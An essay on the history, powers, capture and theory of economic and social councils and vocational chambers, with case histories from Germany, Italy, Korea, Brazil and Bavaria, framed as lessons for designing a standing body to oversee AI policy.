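# What Economic Councils and Vocational Chambers Teach About Designing AI Oversight Bodies

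## What economic councils and vocational chambers are

Most elected legislatures represent people by where they live. Functional representation instead gives seats to occupations, industries or organised interests. Over the past century, states have built two main kinds of body on this principle. An economic and social council is a standing public body in which employers, trade unions and other organised groups advise a government or parliament but cannot make law. A vocational chamber is a house of a legislature in which some or all members represent occupations or fields of knowledge.

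Some people now want a dedicated body to oversee artificial intelligence, and states have long experience with such bodies for the economy and the professions. The question is what that experience predicts about a body for AI. Here, an "AI assembly" means any proposed standing body with its own members that would advise on, scrutinise or decide AI policy. The term excludes regulators staffed by officials, because the older record mostly concerns who sits in an assembly and whether anyone with power listens to it.

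### Four ways to fill the seats

Economic councils mostly rely on interest groups to nominate their members. *EU National Economic and Social Councils and Similar Institutions* (Chabanet and Trechsel, 2011) describes this process in Belgium's Central Economic Council. Employers' organisations and unions propose members in equal numbers, the king appoints them by decree for four years, and those members then choose six outside experts. The employers' organisations and unions are nominating bodies, meaning organisations with a legal right to propose candidates. Austria's Advisory Council for Economic and Social Affairs has no statutory basis and no budget. Four large associations of labour and business each send four members and may withdraw them at any time.

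Other bodies let an occupation vote. In Hong Kong's functional constituencies, the members of a trade or profession, and in some cases companies and associations, elect their own legislator. The Electoral Affairs Commission's *2025 Legislative Council General Election Number of Members to be Returned* lists one seat each for insurance, transport, law and accountancy. For the December 2025 election, the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2025) reported 191,916 registered voters in the functional constituencies, which fill 30 seats, and 4,131,298 in the geographical ones, which fill 20. That is roughly 6,400 voters per functional seat and 207,000 per geographical seat. Ireland's Senate has vocational panels, but sitting politicians, rather than members of the occupations, choose the senators on them.

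A government can also appoint people for what they know. In the Social and Economic Council of the Netherlands (SER), the Crown appoints independent experts, who sit alongside employers and employees.

The last method is sortition, choosing members by lot, usually so that they mirror the population. Sortition is not strictly a form of functional representation, since a person drawn by lot does not represent a trade, but the two have started to mix. The 150 members of France's climate convention, all drawn by lot, met from 2019 in the building of the national economic council. A 2021 law then gave that council a standing role in public participation.

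The official method of selecting members may differ from the one used. Westlake (2016), in *The Antecedents, Origins and Creation of the European Economic and Social Committee*, describes an example from the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the EU. Under its 1951 treaty, European associations of producers, workers and consumers were to organise their own democratic selection of members for a consultative committee. Nobody put this procedure into practice, and national ministers went on nominating the members by default.

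### The ladder of powers

Powers range from writing a report that nobody requested to voting on statutes, and it helps to treat them as a ladder.

The lowest rung is the own-initiative opinion, advice that a body issues without being asked. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) belongs here. It has 175 members and had a budget of €45.1 million in 2023, according to *The role and increasing weight of the Economic and Social Councils* (Mateeva-Kazakova, Poledrini and colleagues, 2024). It also partly belongs on the next rung, because ministers and parliament can ask for its view and the French constitution obliges the government to submit certain long-range planning bills to it. The same study, which covers five countries, found that own-initiative opinions tend to have less impact than requested ones. Its interviewees were officials of the councils themselves, who had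 little reason to criticize their own work, so this finding is more credible than praise from them would have been.

Mandatory referral, the next rung, is a legal duty to ask a body for its opinion before deciding. The EU treaties list fields in which the Commission, the Council and, since 2009, the Parliament must consult the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU's own council of employers, workers and other organised groups. Tunisian law has a stronger version. *The Effectiveness of National Social Dialogue Institutions* (Guardiancich and Molina, 2020) reports that Tunisia's government must consult a national council on bills about work, training and social protection, and that the council's opinion is attached to the bill when it goes to parliament. Both rungs so far give a body only advisory power, the right to give an opinion that decision-makers may ignore. Mandatory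 referral guarantees that the body is consulted, but not that this happens early enough for its opinion to matter.

A suspensive veto lets a body delay a law or force a second vote on it, but the elected house can override the veto. Slovenia's National Council has this power. The constitution gives 18 of its 40 seats to employers, employees, farmers, small trades, the professions and non-commercial fields such as education, and the other 22 to local areas. The council can send a law back within seven days of its passage. To pass it again, the elected National Assembly needs a majority of all its deputies, 46 of 90, whereas a majority of those voting was enough the first time. So the veto matters only when the government's majority is thin or its deputies stay away. Ireland's senate can delay a law by 90 days, which is a weaker power.

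The strongest power these bodies hold is a full vote on laws. Hong Kong's functional constituencies, which represent occupational groups, elect 30 of the 90 members of a legislature that enacts laws and approves public spending, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Quick Information*. A government bill needs a simple majority of the members present, while a bill from an individual member needs a majority in each of two groups, according to the Council's *Legislative Council in Brief*. One group is the 40 members elected by an Election Committee. The other combines the 30 functional members with the 20 directly elected geographical members, so the functional members hold a majority in it.

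Some powers don't fit on the ladder. Belgium's National Labour Council negotiates collective agreements, Portugal's council arbitrates in strikes, and Italy's may introduce bills. A body's place on the ladder also doesn't determine how much influence it has. Guardiancich and Molina distinguish a formal remit from an "effective mandate", which means that the government actually involves the body in decisions on the subject. Slovenia's Economic and Social Council, which is separate from the country's National Council, has little money and rests on an agreement between the parties rather than a law. Guardiancich and Molina still cite it as evidence that a council can be powerful without a firm legal basis.

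### Where these bodies came from

The idea of representing economic interests is older than universal suffrage. French revolutionaries rejected it in 1789 in favour of representing individual citizens, but industry and organised labour kept reviving it. After the revolution of 1848, a commission of some 500 representatives of trades, balanced between employers and employees, spent three months drafting labour laws in Paris. Italy's High Council of Labour began work in 1903, and Westlake, a former secretary general of the EESC, regards it as the first modern institution of this type. Parliaments of the time were elected on a narrow suffrage and unions distrusted them, so a council offered workers representation that they did not get through elections.

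After the First World War, some on the German left wanted an economic parliament with legislative powers. Germany instead set up a provisional advisory council of 326 members, which began in 1920 and never became permanent. France created its National Economic Council in 1925, after years of pressure from its main union confederation. The founders gave it 47 members and deliberately kept it from looking like a second chamber. A 1936 law enlarged it to 260 members in 25 professional groups and let parliament, as well as the government, consult it, but the Second World War ended it.

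Dictatorships adopted these bodies but removed their independence. Mussolini's government abolished the High Council of Labour in 1923, organised the economy by sector into state-controlled corporations, and in 1939 replaced the elected chamber with a Chamber of Fasces and Corporations. Salazar's Portugal kept a Corporative Chamber to advise its assembly until 1974. In Germany, the Nazi government ended the mandates of all the council's members in April 1933, authorised the economics ministry to appoint sixty replacements, and dissolved the body a year later.

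Countries drew opposite lessons from this history. West Germany briefly considered an advisory chamber when drafting its 1949 constitution but rejected it, in part because the old council was associated with the failed Weimar Republic. France wrote an Economic Council into its 1946 constitution, and Italy's new constitution provided for one too. Belgium set up two, in 1948 and 1952, and the Netherlands created the SER in 1950. By then, few people still hoped for a rival to parliament. According to Westlake, Belgium and the Netherlands wanted a way to build consensus in deeply divided societies. In 1957, the Treaty of Rome extended the model to the European level by creating the EESC. Later adopters often turned to it during a crisis or a change of regime, as South Korea did in 1998 under pressure from the International Monetary Fund and Tunisia did after its 2011 revolution.

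The number of economic councils today depends on what counts as one. AICESIS, their world association, has institutions from 72 countries, though it also puts its membership at "almost seventy". A 2017 survey by AICESIS and the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, went to 86 institutions, leaving out some that were dormant or hard to reach. The label is used loosely, and the 45 institutions that replied included the labour ministries of Indonesia and Singapore. "Around seventy countries" is a fair figure for countries with some recognised forum of this kind, but too high for countries with an independent council that has its own members and staff.

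Chabanet and Trechsel found an economic council in 20 of the 27 countries that were then EU members. Germany, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Denmark were among the seven without one. In Sweden, at least, employers and unions normally deal with each other directly. A council may be most attractive where they have no other way to organise their discussions.

Vocational chambers are much rarer than economic councils. *The future of the Seanad*, an article in the Irish magazine eolas, names only Ireland's senate and Slovenia's National Council as second chambers meant to represent vocational interests. Morocco's upper house also belongs on the list, since it reserves two-fifths of its seats for professional chambers, employers and employees. Having so few examples limits how much anyone can infer from them.

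### What counts as success

The SER distinguishes three kinds of effectiveness, which Guardiancich and Molina adopt.

Policy effectiveness, the most obvious kind, means that the council's recommendations become public policy. Agenda effectiveness is influence over which problems politicians and the public take up, for example through research reports or campaigns. Analytical effectiveness is the ability to produce rigorous, independent and current analysis that members and outsiders can use, whether or not a minister acts on it. Guardiancich and Molina treat agenda and analytical effectiveness as inputs to policy effectiveness, which seems right in principle. But years may pass before a report affects policy, and by then nobody can tell which report was responsible.

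Even policy effectiveness is hard to establish. The usual evidence is uptake, meaning that a body's recommendation appears in a later decision, but this does not by itself show that the body caused the decision. A council can have high uptake and no influence if it recommends what the cabinet already intends to do, while one that talks a minister out of a bad bill may leave no trace in the statute book. SER's *How effective are the Council's advisory reports?* says that the effect of the council's advice is hard to put into figures, partly because many reports concern no proposed law.

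Another way to judge the SER is by how often its members agree. More than 80 per cent of its reports have unanimous support, and members disagree on the overall principles in only about 10 per cent. Agreement matters because the SER is meant to bring employers and unions together, and the Dutch government needs the cooperation of both since it cannot set wages alone. But unanimity doesn't prove influence, because members can reach it by choosing mild topics or vague wording as well as by settling a real conflict.

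### Three forms of capture

Capture is control of a body by a party, an organised interest or the government that appoints it, at the expense of the body's original purpose. An employers' delegate who argues for employers on an economic council is doing the job, so that alone is not capture. Capture begins when one side can decide the whole body's conclusions, or when seats stop going to the people the founders intended them for.

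Political parties capture a chamber when politicians fill seats meant for occupations, as they largely have on the Irish panels. An organised interest group can also capture a body by outweighing the others. Brazil's Economic and Social Development Council, which President Lula's government set up in 2003, had 41 members from business and 13 from labour unions, and critics listed the dominance of business among its main weaknesses. Unbalanced membership does not prove that a council's conclusions are biased, particularly if the council only advises, but it makes biased conclusions easier to reach.

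The third form, capture by the appointing government, is the hardest to see from outside, because nearly every council gives the state some say over its members. In all five countries that Mateeva-Kazakova and colleagues examined, political authorities appoint the presidents and some of the members. This exposes the councils to capture, but whether it happens depends on how the appointers use their power and how many seats they control. Italy's 1903 council had 43 members, most of them drawn in one way or another from the state bureaucracy, and labour's few delegates had little chance of outvoting them. Thirty years later, the Nazis took over the German council openly by replacing its members.

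### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on a council or chamber of this kind, and one would be hard to arrange because states don't assign advisory councils at random. Statistical comparison across countries is also limited. Guardiancich and Molina received 45 replies to their questionnaire, which they judged too few for statistical analysis, so they looked only for correlations. Their data came mostly from the councils' own descriptions of themselves.

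The remaining evidence consists of theory, case histories, audits of what councils produce, surveys and interviews, and records of elections and votes. Case histories tend to favour dramatic events, so abolished councils get more attention than uneventful ones that survive. Surveys often question the people with most reason to think the councils' work worthwhile. Voting records are harder to bias in a council's favour, but they exist only for the few bodies with formal powers, and they omit any bill that a government quietly changed beforehand to avoid a fight.

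## Theoretical arguments for and against representing people by occupation

Defenders of functional representation make three claims, often without distinguishing them. They say that representing people by occupation or interest gives them a fairer voice than representing them by where they live, that people who work in a field know more about it than politicians do, and that parliament has too much work and needs another body to take some of it. Each claim supports a different institution. A committee of experts could supply the knowledge without representing anyone, and a second parliament chosen by ordinary voters could take over some of the work.

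British writers argued for all three in roughly the fifteen years after the First World War, when both socialists and conservatives were losing patience with the House of Commons.

### Fairer voice

The Oxford academic G. D. H. Cole was the leading theorist of guild socialism, a movement that wanted workers to run their industries through self-governing guilds. By 1920 he had argued that nobody can represent another human being as a whole, because each person has a will of their own and one will cannot stand in for many. But people join with others for particular purposes, such as running a mine or a football club. They put only part of themselves into each association, and a representative can speak for that part. Cole concluded that representation works only when it concerns a specific function.

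Parliament fails this test badly, since voters choose an MP to deal with whatever comes up. Wright's *Fabianism and Guild Socialism* quotes Cole's verdict that a house claiming to represent everybody in everything usually "represents none of them in anything". Cole wanted a separate body for each main function, with one vote per person in each. A railway worker with children might vote for one body as a railway worker, another as a parent and a third as a user of gas and water. When critics complained that nobody would bother to vote so often, Cole replied that a few keen voters are better than a crowd of uninterested ones.

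He also argued that a geographical constituency stops existing as a group once it has voted, so nobody is left to advise the MP or hold him back. A trade association goes on meeting, so it can criticise its representative throughout his term and can recall him.

Cole, though, rejected vocational chambers because every member votes on every bill, so miners vote on divorce and doctors on tariffs. He wanted the miners' body to govern only mining. A joint council drawn from the main functional bodies would settle disputes between them, more as a court of appeal than as a legislature. Ireland's senators and Hong Kong's functional members deal with bills of every kind, so anyone who defends those chambers needs an argument other than Cole's.

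Sidney and Beatrice Webb led the Fabian Society, a socialist group that favoured state ownership and expert administration. They opposed occupational representation in principle because they expected any self-governing trade to exploit its customers. "No man can be trusted to be judge in his own case", they wrote. They thought ordinary democracy rightly made each person a servant in his own craft, where he knows most, and a master only on the general interest, where he knows no more than anyone else. By 1920 they had softened, seeing more public spirit among organised workers, more education, and better techniques for handing responsibility to groups. Wright doubts that they had moved very far, because in their new scheme workers would mostly give their views while reports from disinterested experts determined the decisions.

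Wright also points out that Cole tended to assume people who share an area of interest also share a policy on it, which seems to me a more damaging weakness than selfishness. People closer to a subject may well disagree about it more. If half the miners want mechanisation and half fear it, a single representative of "the miners" misrepresents one half, much as an MP does.

### Dividing up the seats

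Any functional assembly must decide which functions to represent and how many seats each one gets. In *A Grammar of Politics* (1925), the socialist political theorist Harold Laski called the weighting of one trade against another an "insoluble problem". Territorial seats cause disputes too, but they have an accepted standard, which is that each seat should hold roughly the same number of people. Trades can be weighted by several standards that conflict, such as how many people they employ and how much money they move. Banking employs few people and moves a great deal of money, while farming in the 1920s employed many people and moved little money.

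According to Westlake, Germany's provisional economic council of 1920 had 326 seats, with 68 for agriculture and forestry, 68 for industry, 34 for banks and insurers, 30 for consumers, and 6 for gardening and fishing. Every German was a consumer, yet consumers held less than a tenth of the seats. These figures don't follow from any principle, and the groups that were already strong presumably did best in the bargaining.

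Two books by guild socialists offer replies. *The House of Industry* proposes turning the House of Lords into an industrial chamber and drawing its electorate from an up-to-date census of production, which its author thought he could finish in a week. A census would count workers and output, but someone would still have to choose which to use, and it would leave out people who produce nothing for sale. *Functional Socialism* proposes treating each group as one unit, so that large groups cannot outvote small ones. This gives groups a reason to split. Engineers could triple their votes by dividing into civil, electrical and chemical engineers, unless some authority refused to recognise the split. That authority would then have a good deal of control over the chamber.

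A fixed allocation of seats also becomes outdated. Suppose a law gives textiles ten seats because the industry employs a tenth of the workforce, and forty years later it employs a hundredth. The ten members will vote against any new allocation, and the industries that have grown up since have no members to vote for one. Slovenia wrote its division of seats into its constitution, which makes revision even harder. Cole expected the list of functions to change as society did, and *Functional Socialism* adds that a skill with no value yesterday may be indispensable today. *Functional Socialism* uses this to argue for giving all functions equal standing, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust any fixed list.

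### Whom a member speaks for

A member who represents an occupation may be there to argue for its interests or to use its knowledge to judge what is in the public interest. In *Representative Government and a Parliament of Industry*, Finer (1923) used the German council as his test case for this kind of representation. According to Westlake, the council's members ended up in two competing blocs, employers and employees, with a third group too mixed to balance them.

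Members who take instructions from their trade can deliver its consent, but debate will mostly not change their positions. Cole himself thought strict instructions unworkable, because circumstances change and the delegate would always be waiting for new orders. Members who use their own judgment can change their minds, but they cannot promise that anyone outside the room will go along.

The EU's economic and social committee took the second course, and its members serve in a personal capacity. When it first met in 1958, about three-quarters of its 101 members were presidents, general secretaries or other leading officials of major organisations. *The Economic and Social Committee in EEC decision making* (Lodge and Herman, 1980) explains that these officials had no authority to bind their organisations. The organisations lobbied the European Commission and national ministries directly because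 they expected better results there.

Cole's solution was a representative who decides freely but hears constantly from the members and can lose the seat at any time. This depends on ordinary members following what the representative does. If a few officials ran a trade association, the public and most of the trade would have very little control over its representative.

### Better knowledge

In June 1930 Winston Churchill, then in opposition after five years as finance minister, argued at Oxford that economic questions call for knowledge rather than majority votes. *Parliamentary Government and the Economic Problem* (Churchill, 1930) began by praising the House of Commons as unrivalled at political questions, which a country can largely settle by counting votes. But economic questions, he argued, have right answers, and "You cannot cure cancer by a majority". He added that the right economic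 measures might be very unpopular at first, so no party could carry them while the others opposed it.

His remedy was an "Economic sub-Parliament" about a fifth the size of the Commons, which then had 615 members. Parliament would choose people with high technical and business qualifications, in proportion to party strength. They would debate in public, day after day, without caring who won the next election. Their conclusions would have no legal force, though he hoped a consensus would carry authority. But by the end of the lecture he was asking Parliament to delegate "all the necessary powers and facilities" to such a body, and he never reconciled the two positions.

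Churchill dismissed the idea of a conference of party leaders because they would only restate their differences more politely, but the members he wanted the parties to pick in proportion to their strength may do the same. His cancer comparison is also weak. Everyone wants the patient cured, whereas a tariff makes some people richer and others poorer, and expertise alone cannot settle whose loss matters more. He has a better case for the narrower claim that some policies fail by everyone's standards and that specialists can spot them early. The Spectator's editorial *Getting Away From Party* (1930) took up this narrower claim, complaining that general debate lacked technical knowledge and that parties struck corrupt bargains over economic questions.

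Laski's objection is specific to occupational seats. A doctor elected by other doctors has no special insight into currency and banking, and if he happens to have some, it isn't because he is a doctor. A defender can reply that an assembly pools its members' knowledge, so the doctor earns his seat when a health bill arrives. But the house can get that benefit without giving him a vote on everything else. Laski preferred to attach consultative committees to each government department, and he cited the Consumers' Council that advised Britain's Ministry of Food during the war. He also wanted telephone users and insured patients to form their own associations with their own inspectors. On this view, the need for better knowledge justifies many small bodies close to the decisions but hardly justifies a chamber.

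### Relief for an overloaded parliament

In their 1920 plan for a socialist Britain, the Webbs proposed two parliaments, mainly to divide the work. One would keep foreign affairs, defence and justice, and the other, the Social Parliament, would take over economic and social matters. *Representation without Democracy* (1954) quotes their rule that the Social Parliament must "control but not administer". It would set policy for the nationalised industries, while national boards ran them. A separate department would inspect, audit and report, but could not give the boards orders.

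Beatrice Webb returned to the idea in The Spectator's *Wanted* (1931). She blamed the overwork of some twenty cabinet ministers more than congestion in the Commons. By her estimate, government business had grown tenfold since the 1880s, while the machinery had hardly changed. She proposed a National Assembly that would run a listed set of services, including education, health, housing and unemployment insurance, and could amend the laws on them. Voters would elect it for fixed three-year terms on the same franchise as the Commons. About twenty committees, each with the same party balance as the Assembly, would do the work of ministers.

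No member in this plan represents an occupation. The plan divides the subjects, but the same people vote, in larger constituencies. A month later The Spectator's *Mr. Churchill at Edinburgh* (1931) treated her plan and Churchill's as much the same proposal, although her assembly could make laws and his could only advise.

Subjects are hard to divide between two houses. A bill to restrict picketing, for example, concerns both labour relations and public order, so each house could claim it. *British Ideas of a Social Parliament* (1950) argues that no list of subjects can fix this, because law is a general way of acting and economics is one set of things to act on, so law reaches into every economic question. Webb also left the income tax, death duties and customs with the old Parliament, so her assembly would have run expensive services without controlling the largest taxes. The division would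 probably still have relieved Parliament of some work, since running schools or labour exchanges is mostly routine. But this argument supports an ordinary elected assembly as well as it supports any other kind.

### Why the few organise and the many do not

The Webbs' suspicion of sectional selfishness was mostly a judgement about character. Two American economists later reached a similar conclusion from incentives alone.

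If a rule costs each of five firms 100 million and gives each of 50 million people a benefit worth 20, the firms lose 500 million, the public gains 1,000 million, and the country is 500 million better off. But if one firm can raise the chance of defeating the rule by 15 percentage points by spending 10 million on lobbying, its expected saving is 15 million, so it spends the money even if the other four do nothing. A citizen gains at most 20 from the rule, and one letter or donation will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If everyone gave 1, the public would have 50 million to defend the rule, but each person gets the benefit whether or not they pay, so few will contribute.

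Mancur Olson worked out this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A small group can act when one member gains enough to justify acting alone, but a large group usually can't unless it offers members something they lose by staying out, such as insurance or a professional licence. George Stigler applied the point to government in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries as a rule obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, using it to keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and support prices. He tested this partly on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had longer hauls and so less to fear from road competition.

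An occupational chamber makes this imbalance worse. The five firms' industry has one or more seats, but the 50 million beneficiaries share no occupation, so they have none unless the founders add seats for consumers, as Germany did. Members can also trade votes. Suppose ten industries each face a rule like this one and their delegations agree to block all ten. Together the industries save 5 billion, and the public loses 10 billion in benefits, or 200 a person.

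Legislatures sometimes pass such rules. American laws on car safety and clean air imposed heavy costs on a few companies for small benefits to very many people. The theory predicts pressure, but not that the pressure will always succeed. In an ordinary legislature, a politician can win votes from a scattered public by championing such a rule. In a chamber of occupations, members can win few votes this way because most of them answer to a trade.

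The American political scientist Philippe Schmitter gave defenders a reply to this in his 1974 article "Still the Century of Corporatism?". He defined corporatism as an exchange in which the state gives a few associations a monopoly on representing their fields, and they accept some control over how they choose leaders and what they demand. He distinguished the kind that dictatorships impose, as in Salazar's Portugal, from the kind that grows out of strong associations in democracies. In the democratic kind, unions might hold back wage claims while employers keep investing and the government expands social insurance. Each side can keep the deal because they all expect to bargain again the next year.

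Olson later gave a reason why this might work. An organisation whose members make up a third of the economy bears roughly a third of any harm it does to the whole, so it has a motive for restraint that the five firms lack. But the associations must be very broad and able to bind their members, which members of the EU's committee could not do. The bargain may also harm people outside the associations, such as the unemployed and the founders of new firms. It does not need a chamber either, since employers and unions in Sweden made theirs without even an economic council. Schmitter's account gives some support to councils backed by strong national associations, but very little to occupational members voting on legislation.

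### The second-chamber dilemma

A vocational chamber that overcomes these problems still faces an old objection, usually credited to the Abbé Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution. He is said to have argued that a second chamber is superfluous if it agrees with the first and harmful if it disagrees. In *A Grammar of Politics*, Laski applied this objection to indirectly elected chambers and thought that nominated ones fared no better, because they lack the authority that comes from election. He added that one of two houses will always take the lead and attract the political talent, while the other either lapses into inactivity or opposes bills to get noticed.

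The dilemma is harder to answer for a vocational chamber than for a territorial one. Members of an elected upper house can at least answer that voters chose them too. Members who represent insurance or farming have to explain why a few thousand people in their trade should hold up a law that representatives of the whole electorate have passed.

Sieyès's formula leaves out a middle case, in which a second chamber accepts a bill's aim but corrects a mistake in it. For example, the chamber might support a food safety bill but notice that one clause would close every small abattoir in the country. The elected house never wanted that, so it accepts the amendment without being overruled. Occupational members may be especially good at spotting such mistakes. But this doesn't help where the two houses want different things. One of them then has to prevail, and even *Functional Socialism*, which argues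 for a functional chamber, gives the last word to the Commons. A suspensive veto softens that conflict but doesn't remove it.

### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four predictions that the record can test.

1. Governments will mostly ignore advice that comes without a vote. Ignoring it costs a minister nothing unless he needs the advisers' cooperation, as he may with unions over wages. Economists' sender-receiver model, in which an informed adviser talks to a decision-maker with different aims, gives the same expectation a formal basis. The author of *The House of Industry* imagined the fate of Churchill's sub-parliament: the Prime Minister would thank it warmly, praise its prose, promise close attention, and the House would move on to other business. Cases where a government dropped a plan it wanted, on the advice of people whose goodwill it did not need, would count against this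 prediction.

2. Seats will go to whoever controls nomination, whatever occupation the seat is named after. Parties and governments have permanent organisations and a use for every seat, while most members of a trade have other things to do. Small electorates make the job cheaper. Occupations that regularly choose people whom no party or government backed would be evidence the other way.

3. Chambers with a veto will use it to protect incumbents, meaning the firms and professions that already hold seats. This follows from the example of the five firms. It would be wrong if such chambers often passed rules that cost their own members' trades money for the sake of the general public.

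4. Elected houses will keep such chambers weak. Politicians dislike rivals, and they can say with some justice that only they answer to everyone. The author of *The House of Industry* expected MPs to assert the supremacy of Parliament over organised industry and then to legislate its power away. The same worry shaped France's 1925 council, which, according to The New Republic's *Federal Economic Council*, also had a direct link to the executive. If this prediction holds, chambers strong enough to test the third will be rare, and will exist mainly where the elected house was too weak to prevent them or where a government wanted a check on it. An elected house that freely gave an occupational chamber a power it could not take back would be a clear counterexample.

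## Case histories of chambers that were sidelined, abolished or kept

If governments ignore advisers whose goodwill they do not need, and elected houses keep occupational chambers weak, then most of these bodies should lose their work to others long before anyone closes them. That is roughly what happened in Germany, Italy and Korea. This reasoning does less to explain why Bavaria's ruling party defended a chamber that voters then abolished, or how the Dutch council survived losing its main legal right.

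### Germany's council and its 53 committees

Germany's Provisional Reich Economic Council, which lasted from 1920 to 1934, was a compromise. Some on the left had wanted an economic parliament. Article 165 of the 1919 constitution instead provided for a national economic council that would examine social and economic bills before parliament received them and have a limited right to propose its own. The provisional council was to do this job until lawmakers agreed on a permanent one.

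The council's own committees soon gave officials an easy way around the full assembly. Westlake reports that by 1923 the council had 53 committees and subcommittees, small specialist groups that worked closely with the ministries in their fields. A ministry that wanted an industry's view of a bill could get it from a few people who knew the subject, without waiting for 326 members to debate it. The general assembly met 58 times up to June 1923 and never again. The council cut its committees to eleven, and its board took over approving their recommendations, but by then the assembly had lost its purpose.

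Westlake judges that the council had limited influence, partly because it had no model to follow in dealing with the government and parliament. This fits the assembly better than the committees. Advice given privately to a ministry on a draft bill leaves few traces, and in his account of the council Westlake doesn't follow any single bill from a committee into law. The committees may have had a good deal of influence that the council as a whole never got credit for.

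The members learned from their mistakes. They proposed a permanent council with half as many seats, technical committees only when a subject needed one, and a role in drafting bills as well as commenting on them. Parliament voted on the plan in 1930, but it fell short of the two-thirds majority required to change the constitution.

It is impossible to tell what Germany lost when the Nazis dissolved the council, because it lost its free unions, opposition parties and elected parliament at about the same time. West Germany turned down a successor in 1949. In the mid-1970s a parliamentary commission reconsidered the idea and unanimously rejected it as incompatible with parliament's sovereignty. Governments still needed to talk to employers and unions, and from 1967 to 1977 ministers met both in a forum called Concerted Action, which ended when the unions walked out.

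### Italy's unions and ministers meet elsewhere

Italy's National Council for Economics and Labour (CNEL) had much that the German council lacked. The postwar constitution provides for it, it has money for research, and its membership is fairly balanced. Guardiancich and Molina list 22 members for labour, 17 for business, 9 for the self-employed and the professions and 6 for non-profit organisations, along with 10 experts and a president. It can advise the government and parliament and introduce bills.

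The rules that put the constitution into practice took some of this back. They removed the duty to consult the council, let the government choose the council's president, closed its meetings to the public, and reduced its control over its own budget.

Then, in the boom of the 1960s, Italy's unions became strong enough to deal with ministers directly. The three large confederations had little reason to take a demand to the CNEL, which could only give an opinion on it, when they could take it to the minister who would decide. In the 1990s governments, employers and unions reached a series of national agreements on economic and social policy, but they negotiated them outside the CNEL, the constitutional body meant for such negotiations. As of 2020, none of the CNEL's own bills had produced a law.

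In Italy, both ministers and the advisers themselves bypassed the council, whereas the prediction about ignored advice concerned only ministers. An interest group with strong bargaining power may prefer to deal with the government directly. If the strong groups stop using the council, it has even less to offer a minister, who can get their cooperation without it.

During the debt crisis an emergency law cut the CNEL's membership from 121 to 64. Newspapers and politicians treated the council as a symbol of wasted public money, although its budget was fairly small. In 2016 Matteo Renzi's government proposed abolishing it in a package of constitutional changes that would also have taken away most of the Senate's powers. On 4 December about 59 per cent of voters rejected the package, and Renzi, who had staked his job on the result, resigned. The vote is weak evidence that they supported the CNEL,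 because they had one ballot for the whole package and most of the campaign was about the Senate and Renzi himself. A group of 56 constitutional lawyers made a more considered defence of the council, which they wanted to keep as an intermediary between the authorities and the employers and unions.

The CNEL then started to reform itself under Tiziano Treu, a former labour minister. In August 2023 Giorgia Meloni's government, which opposed a statutory minimum wage, asked the council to study the question. That October a majority of the council advised against a minimum wage, over the objections of two of the three big union confederations. The governing parties then replaced the opposition's minimum wage bill with one of their own. This counts as uptake of the council's advice, but the government had made up its mind before it asked, and the council's president by then was Renato Brunetta,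 a former centre-right minister. The advice probably helped ministers defend their decision more than it helped them reach it.

### Korea's boycotts

President Kim Dae-jung set up the Korea Tripartite Commission in January 1998, after the International Monetary Fund attached conditions to its rescue loans. The commission brought the government, employers and unions together to advise the president, and it quickly produced a "Great Compromise". Employers hoped for a more flexible labour market and accepted reform of the chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate Korean business.

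The commission never repeated that success. The government soon resumed making some reforms on its own, which angered the unions. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), the more militant of the two federations, boycotted the commission on and off, and the employers' federation sometimes walked out in protest at concessions to labour. The parties still signed 166 agreements, but many did not reflect what employees wanted or were only partly carried out.

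Guardiancich and Molina attribute the decline mainly to unequal power. During the crisis the government was weak in its dealings with the IMF, and employers wanted something the unions could give. Afterwards employers could rely on their close ties to government, while the unions were divided and had few allies in parliament. So the commission worked while each side needed the others' consent, as one would expect from Schmitter's account of bargained corporatism.

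In 2018 President Moon Jae-in's government replaced the commission with an Economic, Social and Labour Council, and gave seats to young people, women, workers in irregular jobs and small firms. Its main committee needs a two-thirds majority to decide on an agenda, and at least half of the representatives from each of labour, management and government must be present. This rule prevents any two groups from deciding without the third, but it also lets any one group stop business by staying away, which had been the old commission's main problem. The KCTU had joined the talks about creating the new council, but in 2019 its delegates could not agree to take part in the council itself. The other union federation suspended its participation in December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law.

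### Brazil's council comes and goes with the president

Brazil's Economic and Social Development Council was more closely tied to one politician than any other body in this section. President Lula created it in 2003, borrowing from the Dutch model, and it reported to him. It was meant to bring more people into policymaking. The union confederation CUT considered it important in working out a common response to the 2008 financial crisis.

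Brazil's economic and social council had too many members and met too rarely to do more than debate single issues, and it gave little attention to the poorer north and north-east. It depended on the executive for everything. Congress did not want to share its exclusive right to make laws. But Guardiancich and Molina think the council's greatest weakness was that state governors and parties other than Lula's took no interest in it. This had little effect on its meetings while Lula's party held the presidency. In January 2019 the new president, Jair Bolsonaro, abolished the council as one of his first acts.

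Lula brought the council back when he returned to office in 2023. Despite the earlier complaint about its size, it had 246 members at its first meeting that May. A comparison of Brazilian policy with and without the council would mostly reflect the differences between Lula's party and Bolsonaro. The restarts in Brazil and Korea show that closing an advisory council is seldom final. A president can recreate one quickly because nobody else has to give up power to it.

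### Bavaria votes to do without a senate

Bavaria's Senate, created by the state's 1946 constitution, lasted much longer than any of these presidential councils. Westlake compares its make-up to that of an economic and social council. Its 60 members came from farming, industry, crafts, trade unions, the professions, churches, charities, universities, local government and other fields. They could propose bills, comment on the government's bills, and object to laws passed by the elected house, the Landtag, but the Landtag could dismiss an objection by an ordinary vote. From 1962 the Christian Social Union alone held a majority of the Landtag's seats, so the government could use that majority to dismiss the Senate's objections and did not have to bypass the Senate.

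The Ecological Democratic Party, a small party with no seats in the Landtag, campaigned for a "lean state without a senate" and got just over a tenth of the electorate to sign its petition, enough to force a referendum. The Landtag offered voters a reformed Senate as an alternative. On 8 February 1998, 69 per cent voted for abolition. Turnout was only 40 per cent, so a little over a quarter of those entitled to vote had supported abolition. The Senate closed at the end of 1999, after the state's constitutional court had upheld the result.

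This counts against at least a simple version of the prediction that elected politicians will be hostile to an occupational chamber. The Senate could not stop the Landtag majority, which was willing to keep it. Its weakness protected it from politicians but gave the public no strong reason to pay for it.

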